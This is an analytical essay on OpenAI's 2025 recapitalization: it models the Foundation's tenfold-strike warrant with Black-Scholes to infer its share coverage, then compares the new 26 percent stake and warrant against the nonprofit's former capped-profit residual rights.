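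The settlement method would affect ownership more than wealth. If the share price rose twentyfold in the 100-share example, the Foundation could pay $1,000 in cash for the new shares and own 36 of 110, or 32.7 percent. With net settlement, it would pay nothing and own 29.5 percent. If the company paid the gain in money, the Foundation would still own 26 percent and have $1,000 to spend. A charity with nearly all its assets in one company might prefer the money, although OpenAI promises shares in its summary.

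The journalist Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability." Companies often record a warrant as a liability when they may have to settle it in cash, though other terms can also make it a liability. If the liability is for the Foundation's warrant, the warrant may not simply pay out in ordinary shares.

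The clue is weak, because Zitron's report doesn't name the warrant's holder. The accounts might describe a warrant that another investor held before the recapitalization. Most of the loss also has another source. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post about the leak, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that investors' old convertible interests produced a charge of roughly $30 billion.

### Early exercise and dividends

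OpenAI's phrase "at expiration" implies that the Foundation must wait until 2040. If the contract allowed earlier use, the Foundation could protect itself against a rise in the share price that later reversed. If the share price in 2035 were 14 times its level at closing, for example, the Foundation could take about 29 percent of the covered shares and sell some of them. By acting early, it would give up whatever the warrant might have earned in the last five years.

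Dividends could prevent the warrant from paying even if OpenAI Group did very well. When a company pays a dividend, its share price falls by roughly the amount paid, and a warrant holder receives none of the dividend. Suppose OpenAI Group's shares return 18 percent a year for 15 years. If the company reinvests everything, the share price rises twelvefold and the warrant pays. If it distributes about 3 percent of its value every year, the price grows by about 15 percent a year and reaches 8.1 times its starting level, which leaves the warrant worthless. The Foundation would still collect dividends on its ordinary shares.

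If a company spends the same money on buybacks instead of dividends, it has fewer shares left, and the price of each stays on the 18 percent path. OpenAI Group's directors could therefore decide whether the warrant pays by choosing between dividends and buybacks. Many warrants have terms that lower the strike price after large dividends to avoid this problem. OpenAI does not mention such an adjustment in its summary.

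### A stock market listing, a merger or a share split

Some warrants in private companies expire or convert automatically when the company lists on a stock exchange. The Foundation's warrant would be worthless if it had to convert at today's share price, which is about a fifth of the strike price. OpenAI's statement that the warrant expires after 15 years suggests that it would remain in force after a listing. Because a listing is planned for the first half of 2027, the term covering what happens to the warrant at listing could matter sooner than the other missing terms.

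The payout is harder to work out in a takeover. Suppose that in 2033 a buyer offers seven times the closing price. The offer would be below the warrant's strike, but the warrant would still be valuable because it would have seven years left and the share price would need to grow by only about 5 percent a year to reach the tenfold strike. A contract that paid only the excess over the strike would give the Foundation nothing for it. A more protective contract would require the buyer to take over the warrant or pay its estimated value. Even without that protection, the Foundation would have some bargaining power because most takeovers need its approval.

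Companies often split their shares before a listing to bring the price down. In a ten-for-one split, each $10 share becomes ten $1 shares. Without an adjustment, the share price would have to rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold to reach a $100 strike. Warrants almost always include an adjustment that divides the strike by ten and multiplies the number of covered shares by ten, leaving the holder as well off as before. A less routine case is a spin-off, in which OpenAI Group would turn a division into a separate company and give its shareholders stock in it. OpenAI Group's share price would fall, and the Foundation would need an adjustment to avoid losing part of the warrant's value.

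### Selling, changing or enforcing the warrant

Selling the warrant, if the Foundation can, would raise money for grants long before 2040 but pass the chance of a large payment to the buyer. Otherwise, the warrant can't fund any spending for 15 years unless the Foundation borrows against it. Companies often restrict such transfers to control who becomes a large shareholder.

The two sides could also agree to change the contract. The California memorandum requires advance notice of several kinds of changes to the Foundation's rights, but it does not mention the warrant. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so nearly the same people would be negotiating for both sides.

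thezvi doubts that OpenAI Group would honour the warrant at all, given how much he thinks the nonprofit lost in the recapitalization. That seems too pessimistic. The warrant is a contractual right belonging to a charity, and state attorneys general can go to court to protect charitable assets. But a quiet amendment would be harder for them to challenge than an open refusal to pay, especially if nobody outside had seen the original terms.

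In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the economics of the warrant immediately. In September 2026, the group listed eight topics for OpenAI Group's first annual report. The warrant is not on that list, though the group does ask there whether the Foundation would keep control if OpenAI Group went public.

The planned listing may provide the answers. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, expected it to reveal the final versions of the leaked accounts. Those could identify who holds the warrant listed in the leaked versions. US companies that register shares for sale to the public must also generally file their important contracts as exhibits, and a warrant held by the company's controlling shareholder would be hard to leave out.

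## Putting a value on the warrant

The Foundation valued its rights to OpenAI Group shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, although a warrant with a tenfold strike would have paid nothing at that day's share price. Both can be true under an option-pricing model. The model can also be used to roughly estimate how many shares the warrant covers, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If the $26.8 billion is the value of the warrant, the warrant probably covers between a tenth and a quarter of the company. Under the same model, the warrant has only about a 3 percent chance of paying anything.

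### The figures in the tax filing

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times described the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. According to EconoTimes, the year-end total of $167 billion consisted of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation began the year with about $14 million. Nearly all of the increase came from the recapitalization, not from investment returns. The opening figure evidently included little or no value for the profit rights that the nonprofit later exchanged.

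News reports on the filing refer to "rights" rather than a warrant, but the two are almost certainly the same. Νιάκα (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation*, for a Greek news site, that the 26 percent stake did not include these rights, and OpenAI also describes the warrant as additional to the 26 percent. OpenAI has announced no other right of the Foundation to receive shares.

### Why $140.2 billion and not $130 billion

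The year-end figure for the equity is about 8 percent higher than the $130 billion Taylor announced in October. Rounding explains little of the difference, since even 26.5 percent of $500 billion is $132.5 billion.

A higher share price is the simplest explanation. If the Foundation still held 26 percent, $140.2 billion implies that OpenAI Group was worth $539 billion. Two months later, investors agreed to a price that valued the existing business at $730 billion. A valuer working on the year-end figures may have given that price some weight, and a weight of about 17 percent would be enough to reach $539 billion.

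The valuer may also have counted shares differently. OpenAI's percentages seem to include shares that employees and others could claim later. If the valuer left out about 7 percent of the total for that reason, each remaining share would be worth 8 percent more. Alternatively, the equity figure may include some value for the Class N shares, which carry control of the board.

The difference between the two valuations, whatever the reason for it, matters little for the warrant. The estimates below value the company at $539 billion. Using $500 billion would raise the central estimate of the shares covered from 14 to 15 percent of the company.

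### Where to look for the valuation method

Readers can check the $14 million in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Tax-exempt organizations file this return every year on Form 990, and the public can inspect it. But the form reveals little about how a filer valued its investments. On the investments schedule, filers state whether they used cost or year-end market value, which they can do without naming a valuation model or the volatility they assumed.

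Audited accounts would be more useful, because American accounting rules require an organization to describe how it valued assets that have no market price. California requires larger charities to have their accounts audited and to let the public see them. But those accounts might not show the warrant. A parent organization generally has to combine its accounts with those of a company it controls, and the warrant would cancel out in combined accounts because it is a claim by one part of the group on another.

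OpenAI's leaked accounts don't settle the warrant's value. Zitron and Quartz (2026) report a loss of $41.55 billion, and subtracting the charge of about $30 billion for convertible interests leaves roughly $11.5 billion. A change in the value of the Foundation's warrant can't easily explain that much. If the share price rose 8 percent between the closing and the end of the year, the model described below would add only about $2.5 billion to the warrant's value. Either other items make up most of the remainder, or the valuers changed other inputs as well as the share price.

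The share count may not become public as soon as the planned stock market listing suggests. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) wrote that OpenAI would probably leave the count out of its S-1. He also marked OpenAI down on governance because, without the count, investors cannot work out how much the warrant might dilute them.

His forecast seems too pessimistic, given how much other companies publish about similar contracts. Three weeks before the recapitalization, the chipmaker AMD granted OpenAI a warrant. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) lists 160 million shares at a purchase price of one cent each. Because that price is so low, the warrant is worth about the number of shares times their market price once its conditions are met. The Foundation's warrant has a purchase price far above the market price, so valuing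 it requires a pricing model.

### Why a warrant that would pay nothing today has value

Suppose a share costs $10 and will be worth either $200 or nothing in 15 years. A warrant lets its holder buy the share for $100 then. It pays $100 if the share is worth $200, and nothing otherwise.

Half a share has the same payoff, $100 or nothing, and costs $5 today, so the warrant must also be worth $5. At any other price, a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. Nobody has to estimate how likely the share is to reach $200, because the $10 share price already reflects investors' views on that.

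The spread of outcomes does matter. If the good outcome were $1,000 instead of $200 and the share still cost $10, the warrant would pay $900, the same as nine-tenths of a share, so it would be worth $9. A wider spread makes the warrant more valuable because the gain in the good outcome grows while the loss in the bad outcome stays the same.

The Black-Scholes model, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, extends this argument to a share that can end at any price. It assumes the share price moves constantly in small random steps. A trader could copy the option's payoff by buying a fraction of a share, partly with borrowed money, and adjusting that fraction as the price moved. The option's value is the cost of copying its payoff this way.

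Volatility determines how widely the possible future share prices are spread. In about two years out of three, a share with a volatility of 50 percent ends the year between 39 percent lower and 65 percent higher than it started, apart from its general trend. Large, established companies usually have volatilities of 25 to 35 percent, and young technology companies can be well above 50 percent.

### The formula, worked through

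For a share that pays no dividends, the model gives:

value per covered share = S₀ × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S₀/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

- S₀ is the share price today.
- K is the strike price.
- T is the number of years until expiration.
- r is the interest rate on safe bonds, compounded continuously.
- σ is the volatility.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

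This example uses a share price of $1, a strike price of $10, a term of 15 years, a volatility of 50 percent and an interest rate of 4.2 percent, which is close to the yield on ten-year US government bonds at the end of 2025.

1. The strike costs $5.33 in today's money, because $5.33 invested at 4.2 percent grows to $10 in 15 years.
2. Volatility over the whole period, σ√T, is 0.5 × 3.87, or 1.94.
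3. That makes d₁ about 0.10 and d₂ about −1.83.
4. On the bell curve, Φ(d₁) is 0.542 and Φ(d₂) is 0.0335.
5. The value is 0.542 − 5.33 × 0.0335, or about $0.36.

A warrant on one share is therefore worth about 36 percent as much as the share. In the formula, Φ(d₂) is the chance that the warrant pays off, and the term containing it is the expected cost of the strike. The other term is the value today of the shares the holder would receive in the cases where the warrant pays off.

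### From $26.8 billion to a number of shares

If OpenAI Group was worth $539 billion at the end of the year, 1 percent of its shares was worth $5.39 billion. At 50 percent volatility, a warrant on that 1 percent would be worth 0.363 times as much, or $1.96 billion. Dividing the warrant's $26.8 billion value by $1.96 billion gives 13.7, so the warrant would cover shares equal to about 14 percent of the company. The table repeats the calculation for other volatilities.

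| Volatility | Value of the warrant per covered share, as a fraction of the share price | Chance of ending above the strike | Shares covered, as a percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08 | 2.2% | 62% |
| 40% | 0.21 | 3.2% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 3.3% | 14% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.64 | 2.4% | 8% |

The last column is an inference that no document from OpenAI or the Foundation confirms. Its figures fall as volatility rises because the warrant is then worth more per covered share, so fewer shares are needed to reach $26.8 billion. The 30 percent row is hard to believe because other investors are unlikely to have accepted a warrant on three-fifths of the company. The valuer presumably used a higher volatility.

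The estimate also assumes that the warrant is a call option, that the $26.8 billion is its fair value, and that the valuer used something like Black-Scholes. The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping volatility at 50 percent.

| Changed assumption | Shares covered |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The strike is ten times the October price, which was 8% below the December price | 13% |
| The interest rate is 5.2% | 13% |
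| The company pays a dividend of 1% a year | 17% |
| The valuer deducted a quarter because the warrant is hard to sell | 18% |
| The share price did not yet allow for dilution by the warrant | 16% |
| The warrant is a block grant with no purchase price | 9% |
| The $26.8 billion is the value of the covered shares, not of the warrant | 5% |

The table includes a dilution row because informed investors would already pay less for their shares if they expected the warrant to dilute them. But investors don't know how many shares the warrant covers, so the price may not fully reflect the dilution.

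The 5 percent row comes from an ambiguity in the reporting. "Rights to shares worth $26.8 billion" could mean that the rights are worth that much or that the shares are. In the second case, the warrant would be worth only about $10 billion at 50 percent volatility. That reading is less likely, because it would mean the Foundation's tax filing overstated the warrant's value by about $17 billion by counting the shares as an asset without subtracting the tenfold price it must pay for them.

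The payoff formula gives dollar amounts once the number of shares is known or inferred. If the share price ends at twenty times its closing level, a warrant on 14 percent of the company would bring in roughly $700 billion, before subtracting the fall in value of the Foundation's other shares. The lowest estimate, 10 percent, gives about $490 billion, and the highest, 24 percent, gives about $1.2 trillion. At the same price, the Foundation's original shares would be worth about $2.6 trillion, which would still be most of its wealth.

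Other investors can use the same range to estimate their dilution. At a twentyfold increase, the new shares would reduce each investor's stake by about a twentieth to a ninth. A holder with 10 percent of the company would end up with roughly 9 to 9.5 percent.

### Most of the value is in a few extreme outcomes

At 50 percent volatility, the warrant ends worthless in about 97 of every 100 outcomes. In the other three, the share price averages about 30 times its starting level. At that price the warrant pays $20 for every $1 of a covered share's starting price, so it can be worth 36 cents today even though a payoff is unlikely.

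Even within those three outcomes, more than a third of the value comes from cases in which the share price rises over a hundredfold, which have about a one in 800 chance in the model. A hundredfold rise would make OpenAI Group worth $50 trillion without counting any new shares, or around two-fifths of the world's annual economic output. If the payoff stopped growing once the share price had risen fiftyfold, the warrant would be worth 0.23 of a share instead of 0.36.

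In half of the model's outcomes, the shares lose more than 70 percent of their value over the 15 years. Large price swings have this effect because a share that halves must then double to recover. The average outcome is still a gain because a few very large gains outweigh the many losses.

The 3 percent chance of a tenfold rise assumes that OpenAI Group's shares grow on average at the safe interest rate, here 4.2 percent, so it is not a forecast of whether OpenAI will succeed. Black-Scholes makes this assumption for every share because a trader could copy the option's payoff without knowing the share's expected return. Investors in a risky company expect more than the safe rate. If the shares returned 12 percent a year on average, with the same volatility, the chance of a tenfold rise would be about 10 percent. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2040 might put it higher still,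 and nothing in the filing suggests they are wrong.

### Why a 15-year model of an AI company is fragile

Volatility is the weakest input. Exchange-traded options rarely run for more than about three years, so their prices can't be used to infer the volatility investors expect over 15 years. OpenAI Group's share price is visible only when it raises money, which it has done twice since the closing. A valuer therefore has to estimate volatility from listed companies that seem similar, and using 60 percent instead of 40 percent more than doubles the warrant's value per covered share.

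The model holds volatility constant, but a company that grew tenfold from $500 billion would be among the largest in the world, and its value would probably swing less than it does now. If volatility is 60 percent for five years and 30 percent for the next ten, the warrant is worth 0.25 of a share, about half its value at a constant 60 percent. The inferred number of shares then doubles, to 20 percent of the company.

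OpenAI Group shares don't trade freely, so a trader can't copy the option by constantly buying and selling them, as the formula assumes. Without that trading, the warrant's price need not match the formula. A buyer would have to wait until 2040 with no way to offset the risk and would probably ask for a discount.

Black-Scholes may also assume the wrong distribution of outcomes. It has the share price drift in small steps, but an AI company could suddenly lose its market to a rival's model or gain one through a breakthrough. The cases where the price rises a hundredfold are the most doubtful, because a government might heavily tax, break up or take over a company approaching a value of $50 trillion, which could keep the price from rising that far. Much of the warrant's value comes from those cases, so an error in modeling them can change the warrant's estimated value far more than that of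 the ordinary shares.

Even the starting share price is open to dispute. OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it cash, according to Zitron. The rest of its $500 billion valuation depended on expected future profits. Rolfes calculates that to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would need about $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment, in 2030. The company lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If investors have overpaid for the shares, the model will overvalue the warrant too.

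The $26.8 billion figure is also a year old. At the autumn 2026 share price, the same model with 50 percent volatility would give the warrant a value of close to $70 billion.

### A minimum that needs no model

The right to buy a share can never be worth more than the share, since anyone could buy the share instead. So if the Foundation's rights were worth $26.8 billion, the shares they cover were worth at least that much, or about 5 percent of OpenAI Group at a company value of $539 billion. This minimum doesn't depend on volatility or the shape of the curve, and it also holds if the filing valued the shares rather than the rights.

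The $26.8 billion minimum would still be 3.7 percent of the company at the higher valuation of $730 billion that investors agreed to in February 2026.

This is enough to test part of OpenAI's claim that the Foundation is positioned to be the largest long-term beneficiary. If neither trades its shares, the Foundation would need a warrant for about 2 percent to be ahead of Microsoft after a twentyfold rise. The warrant is larger than that even at 3.7 percent, unless the $26.8 billion includes something else or the valuer priced the warrant far too high.

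## Comparing the package with the profit rights given up

The nonprofit's old profit rights would have paid it very little if OpenAI did moderately well and almost everything if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. Its new shares pay about a quarter of the profits in both cases. Based on the best figures disclosed in court, the old rights would pay more once OpenAI's lifetime payouts passed roughly $350 billion. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion under the old terms, the nonprofit gave up more than it received, probably well over $100 billion more. The exchange could still have been fair if OpenAI would have been worth far less without it, which is roughly what OpenAI argues.

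### How the capped structure worked

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit gave it assets and received two kinds of profit right in return. OpenAI's lawyers described both to California's attorney general in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). One was a capped stake, which an independent valuation had matched to the value of the assets. The other was a residual stake, which entitled the nonprofit to all the profit left after every capped holder had received its maximum.

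Each investor's cap was a multiple of the money it put in. The multiple was 100 in the first round. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* gives the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. Later investors got lower multiples. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiples were in "single digits now."

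OpenAI never published the full terms. The Wall Street Journal reported the order of payments in October 2024, and Matt Levine set it out in his Money Stuff column *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024).

| OpenAI's total profits to date | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| From there up to the caps | 49% | 49% | 2% |
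| Above the caps | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The third row matches the roughly 2 percent stake that the press had attributed to the nonprofit since 2023, but most of the value was in the last row.

Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's centre on nonprofits, told Rob Wiblin in a 2024 interview that the nonprofit had a further protection. She said that Microsoft and other investors had no claim on profits from AGI, and that the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. The calculations below leave out this protection, so they may understate what the nonprofit gave up.

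### How high the caps were

Levine didn't know what the caps were, so he assumed for illustration that Microsoft could earn at most ten times the $13.75 billion it had invested. On that assumption, Microsoft would reach its cap when OpenAI's total profits reached about $272 billion.

The Musk litigation later produced better figures. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that lists Microsoft's caps as 20 times its $1 billion investment of 2019, 6 times its $2 billion of 2021 and 6 times its $10 billion of 2023. These add up to $92 billion. The same number appears in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

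The filing puts the combined maximum for all outside investors at $261 billion. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a timeline of the case, cites a court order that describes the cap as "north of $250 billion." Levine's total was therefore about right, although his guess for Microsoft was too high.

These caps were generous. Microsoft's finance chief noted that the cap on the 2019 investment exceeded the value of 90 percent of public companies, and Microsoft asked OpenAI to leave the 20-fold multiple out of the public announcement. Even specialists had the wrong numbers while the restructuring was being negotiated. In 2024, Loui thought Microsoft's multiple was 100, which would have let the company collect more than $1 trillion.

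The caps could also rise. Musk's lawyers wrote that the $60 billion cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment grew by 20 percent a year. Press reports gave 2025 as the starting date, and according to the forum post, OpenAI had never acknowledged the change. If the increases compound, the cap would reach about $149 billion after five years and $924 billion after fifteen.

### The old and new rights compared

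Let D be everything OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and C the total payouts at which all the caps are full. When D is larger than C, the nonprofit receives:

old rights = 0.02 × C + (D − C)

new stake = 0.26 × D

The new stake pays more than the old rights when D is less than 1.32 times C, and less when D is greater. With Levine's C of $272 billion, the two are equal when D is $360 billion. The table uses the same C and leaves out the warrant and any dilution.

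| OpenAI's lifetime payouts | Old rights pay | New stake pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $272 billion | $5 billion | $71 billion |
| $360 billion | $93 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $233 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $733 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The formula gives the nonprofit 2 percent from the first dollar, though it received nothing from the first $17.5 billion. Correcting this moves the crossover by less than $1 billion, while the value of C affects it much more.

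| Assumption about the caps | C | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| The $261 billion covers everyone except the nonprofit | $266 billion | $352 billion |
| Levine's illustration | $272 billion | $360 billion |
| Microsoft's 2023 cap has grown for 5 years | $357 billion | $473 billion |
| Employees' payouts come on top of the $261 billion | $450 billion | $596 billion |
| New investors add $122 billion with sixfold caps | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
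| Microsoft's 2023 cap has grown for 15 years | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

Fundraising dilutes the new stake, and it could also have weakened the old rights, as the row on new investors shows. If OpenAI had raised its $122 billion of March 2026 under the old structure and promised investors six times their money back, $732 billion would have gone to them before the nonprofit's residual stake paid anything more.

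### Lifetime payouts are not market value

A cap of $272 billion isn't directly comparable to the $500 billion that investors thought OpenAI was worth in October 2025. The caps apply to the total dollars OpenAI pays out, however many years that takes. A market value is what investors would pay today for all future payouts, and they pay less for money that arrives later.

Suppose a company pays out $50 billion a year for 30 years, or $1.5 trillion in total. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return would pay about $470 billion for the whole company. If C is $272 billion, the caps are reached during the sixth year, and the nonprofit then collects the full $50 billion a year for the remaining 24 years. At the same 10 percent return, the nonprofit's old rights are worth about $273 billion today, compared with $123 billion for a 26 percent stake.

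A company's lifetime payouts can therefore be well past the crossover while its market value is still below $500 billion. But OpenAI was far from paying anything out. Obsolete, a newsletter that covered the restructuring closely, put OpenAI's projected cash burn at $115 billion through 2029. OpenAI had warned investors in the capped company that it might never make a profit, or might reinvest everything it earned. The old rights had value only if OpenAI eventually made large payouts.

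### Two options on extreme success

The residual stake worked like a call option on the whole company, with a strike price of C. It paid nothing until total payouts reached C, and every dollar after that belonged to the nonprofit.

The warrant is also a call option, but its strike, the tenfold threshold, corresponds to a company value of $5 trillion at the closing share count, compared with perhaps $270 billion for the old option. The warrant probably covers between a tenth and a quarter of the company, while the old option covered all of it.

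The warrant therefore does little to close the gap. If it covers 14 percent of the company and the share price rises twentyfold, the original shares would be worth $10 trillion. With the new shares included, OpenAI Group would be worth $10.7 trillion, and the Foundation would own about 31 percent of it, worth $3.3 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get about $10.4 trillion of $10.7 trillion in payouts to the owners.

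The new package does better when OpenAI does poorly. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion in total, the 26 percent stake brings in $52 billion and the old rights bring in $4 billion at most. The new package may well have a better than even chance of paying more. In the option model used to value the warrant, with 50 percent volatility, the new stake pays more in about two-thirds of outcomes. The old rights have the higher average because they pay so much more in the remaining third.

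A charity could reasonably prefer the package that pays out in more scenarios, because the first $50 billion probably does more good than the last $50 billion of several trillion. This argument has limits. Both packages depend on one company, and a charity whose mission concerns AGI has a particular reason to want money if AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich.

### What the old rights were worth in October 2025

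A claim that can never pay more than $272 billion can't be worth more than that. If the caps were fixed at that level and OpenAI was worth $500 billion under the old terms, the nonprofit's rights were worth at least the remaining $228 billion. The nonprofit received shares worth $130 billion and a warrant worth roughly $25 billion at the October price, about $155 billion in total.

The $228 billion is a minimum because it assumes that investors receive their full caps immediately. They would actually have to wait, and might never get that much. The Black-Scholes model can roughly account for both the delay and the uncertainty. If all the payouts come at the end of 15 years, with volatility at 50 percent and interest at 4.2 percent, the old rights were worth about $420 billion. Volatility matters less here than for the warrant because OpenAI was already worth more than the strike. The result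 stays between $380 billion and $460 billion for any volatility from 30 to 70 percent.

If Microsoft's 2023 cap grew by 20 percent a year for all 15 years, the old rights were worth about $320 billion, still twice the value of the new package.

Microsoft's side of the exchange supports the same conclusion. Its claims could pay at most $92 billion before the yearly increases, and it received shares worth $135 billion with no limit on their future value. This doesn't prove that Microsoft was overpaid, because the increases could eventually have lifted its caps far above $135 billion, and it negotiated new partnership terms at the same time. But a holder of capped claims rarely gets more than the cap for them unless it has a strong bargaining position.

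All of these estimates value OpenAI at $500 billion, a price set by buyers who expected the profit caps to be removed. If OpenAI had kept the caps and struggled to raise money, both the company and the nonprofit's rights would have been worth less. In the same model, the old rights are worth as much as the new package when OpenAI is worth about $210 billion with fixed caps, or $290 billion with rising ones. The exchange was therefore good for the nonprofit if the recapitalization roughly doubled OpenAI's value.

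### From $37.5 billion to $130 billion

In autumn 2024, reports suggested that OpenAI would give the nonprofit a stake of about $37.5 billion. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* found that valuation experts could not say whether the right figure was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI had reported no "controlled entities" in a tax filing, and Loui inferred from this that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits, or at most $78.5 billion at the valuation of the time.

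By January 2025 the reported figure had fallen to about $30 billion. In February a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, and OpenAI rejected the offer.

| Date | Figure for the nonprofit | OpenAI's valuation | Share of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | $37.5 billion | $157 billion | 24% |
| January 2025 | $30 billion | $157 billion to $340 billion | 9% to 19% |
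| February 2025, Musk's bid | $97.4 billion | $157 billion to $340 billion | 29% to 62% |
| October 2025 | $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% |

The January and February rows give a range because OpenAI's last completed funding round had valued it at $157 billion, while it was reportedly raising money at a $340 billion valuation.

The dollar value of the nonprofit's stake more than tripled between the first report and the closing, mostly because OpenAI's valuation rose. The percentage barely changed, since Levine had already cited a report by The Information in October 2024 that the nonprofit would own at least 25 percent. The nonprofit also obtained the warrant and kept control, which the first plan would have taken away.

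A rising valuation should have increased the nonprofit's percentage. Levine converted Microsoft's old claim into a percentage by treating OpenAI's valuation as its total profits and working out how they would be divided. The same method gives the nonprofit about 2 percent at a valuation of $157 billion, because payouts to the capped holders would still be below their limits, and 47 percent at $500 billion. Levine called his method crude, and at low valuations it badly undervalues the old rights because it ignores the chance that profits turn out much higher than expected.

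Musk's bid is weak evidence of a fair price. OpenAI's lawyers called it irrelevant because the nonprofit was not selling control, and a sham because Musk owned a competitor. The first objection is sound because a buyer would have paid for control as well as profits, and the Foundation still has control. Musk's lawyers gave the second some support by offering to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, but a bidder with tactical motives may still have to pay if the seller accepts. The bid at least made a $30 billion stake harder to defend.

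### The case that the nonprofit lost hundreds of billions

thezvi puts the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion and thinks a plausible case exists for more than $500 billion. His reasoning is that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and the nonprofit owned nearly all of the profits in those futures. The Midas Project reaches a similar view and puts the loss at tens or hundreds of billions. It cites a promise by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

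The lower figure is close to the $265 billion gap between the two packages in the option model with fixed caps. The higher figure can't be right at a company value of $500 billion, because the nonprofit kept a quarter of the company. It is more plausible at the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly hoped for in a stock market listing. At that valuation, with C at $272 billion, the old rights would be worth at least $733 billion and a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion.

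Some estimates are much higher. The journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted by thezvi, used the economist Anton Korinek's work on the value of AGI to derive a company value of $30.9 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit. thezvi calls this calculation "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit is worth less as profits grow. Still, it shows how much of the old rights' value depended on outcomes that nobody can price with confidence.

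### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because the company couldn't offer them ordinary equity. The investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand it back with 9 percent interest if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, according to Transformer. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion commitment depended on the restructuring and the removal of the caps, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.

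A holder who gives up part of a company can still end up richer if the company's value rises enough. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives the example of a company worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit governance and $100 billion without it. A nonprofit that trades the whole $30 billion company for 40 percent of the $100 billion one gains $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that shares would give the nonprofit access to money sooner than a claim on distant profits would.

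thezvi accepts that new investors may have needed uncapped shares, but asks why OpenAI also removed the caps of investors who had already paid. Microsoft's money was spent, and lifting its cap raised nothing. He also doubts that the October 2024 investors would have asked for refunds after OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled.

This objection is strong, and Levine's analysis supports it. He noted that OpenAI could become a conventional company for new investors and leave Microsoft's old claim in place. In his view, the difficulty was practical, because buyers of new shares would first have to work out what Microsoft's complicated claim was worth. That would have made the shares harder to sell, but it seems a poor reason to give up a right worth hundreds of billions.

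A better explanation is that OpenAI couldn't complete the restructuring without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft could therefore ask for a lot in return, much of it at the nonprofit's expense. Whether the nonprofit's directors should have accepted depends on how badly the company needed the deal. Without the independent advisers' calculations, outsiders can't tell how the directors valued the old rights, or what they thought OpenAI would have been worth had it kept the caps.

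The board's unanimous approval is also less reassuring than it would be in an ordinary sale, because the nonprofit's directors oversaw the company on the other side of the exchange and one of them was that company's chief executive. Loui had warned a year earlier that the nonprofit had no real resources of its own to bargain with.

### What can't be priced

Not For Private Gain declines to call the exchange fair or unfair on the published terms, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the economics of the warrant nor the profit caps in force before the recapitalization. It proposes using the financial projections OpenAI showed its investors to calculate the expected value of the old profit rights, then comparing that value with the stake and warrant. The group thinks the new package is unlikely to be worth as much as the old rights, and says that anything less would be a loss for the public.

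The test is good because it would hold OpenAI to its own forecasts. If OpenAI tells investors to expect enormous profits, it can't consistently tell its nonprofit parent that profits above the caps are too unlikely to matter. Levine expected a similar argument in the talks with Microsoft, where OpenAI's bankers would have reason to predict huge profits because Microsoft's capped claim would then be a smaller share of the total.

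Loui was mainly concerned about control. She told Wiblin that the nonprofit mattered because of its position in the middle of a company building AGI, which was "pretty hard to compensate." Transformer reports that Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the law required payment for everything the nonprofit lost, including control, while Karen Blackistone, an investment firm's general counsel, saw no duty to pay for control separately.

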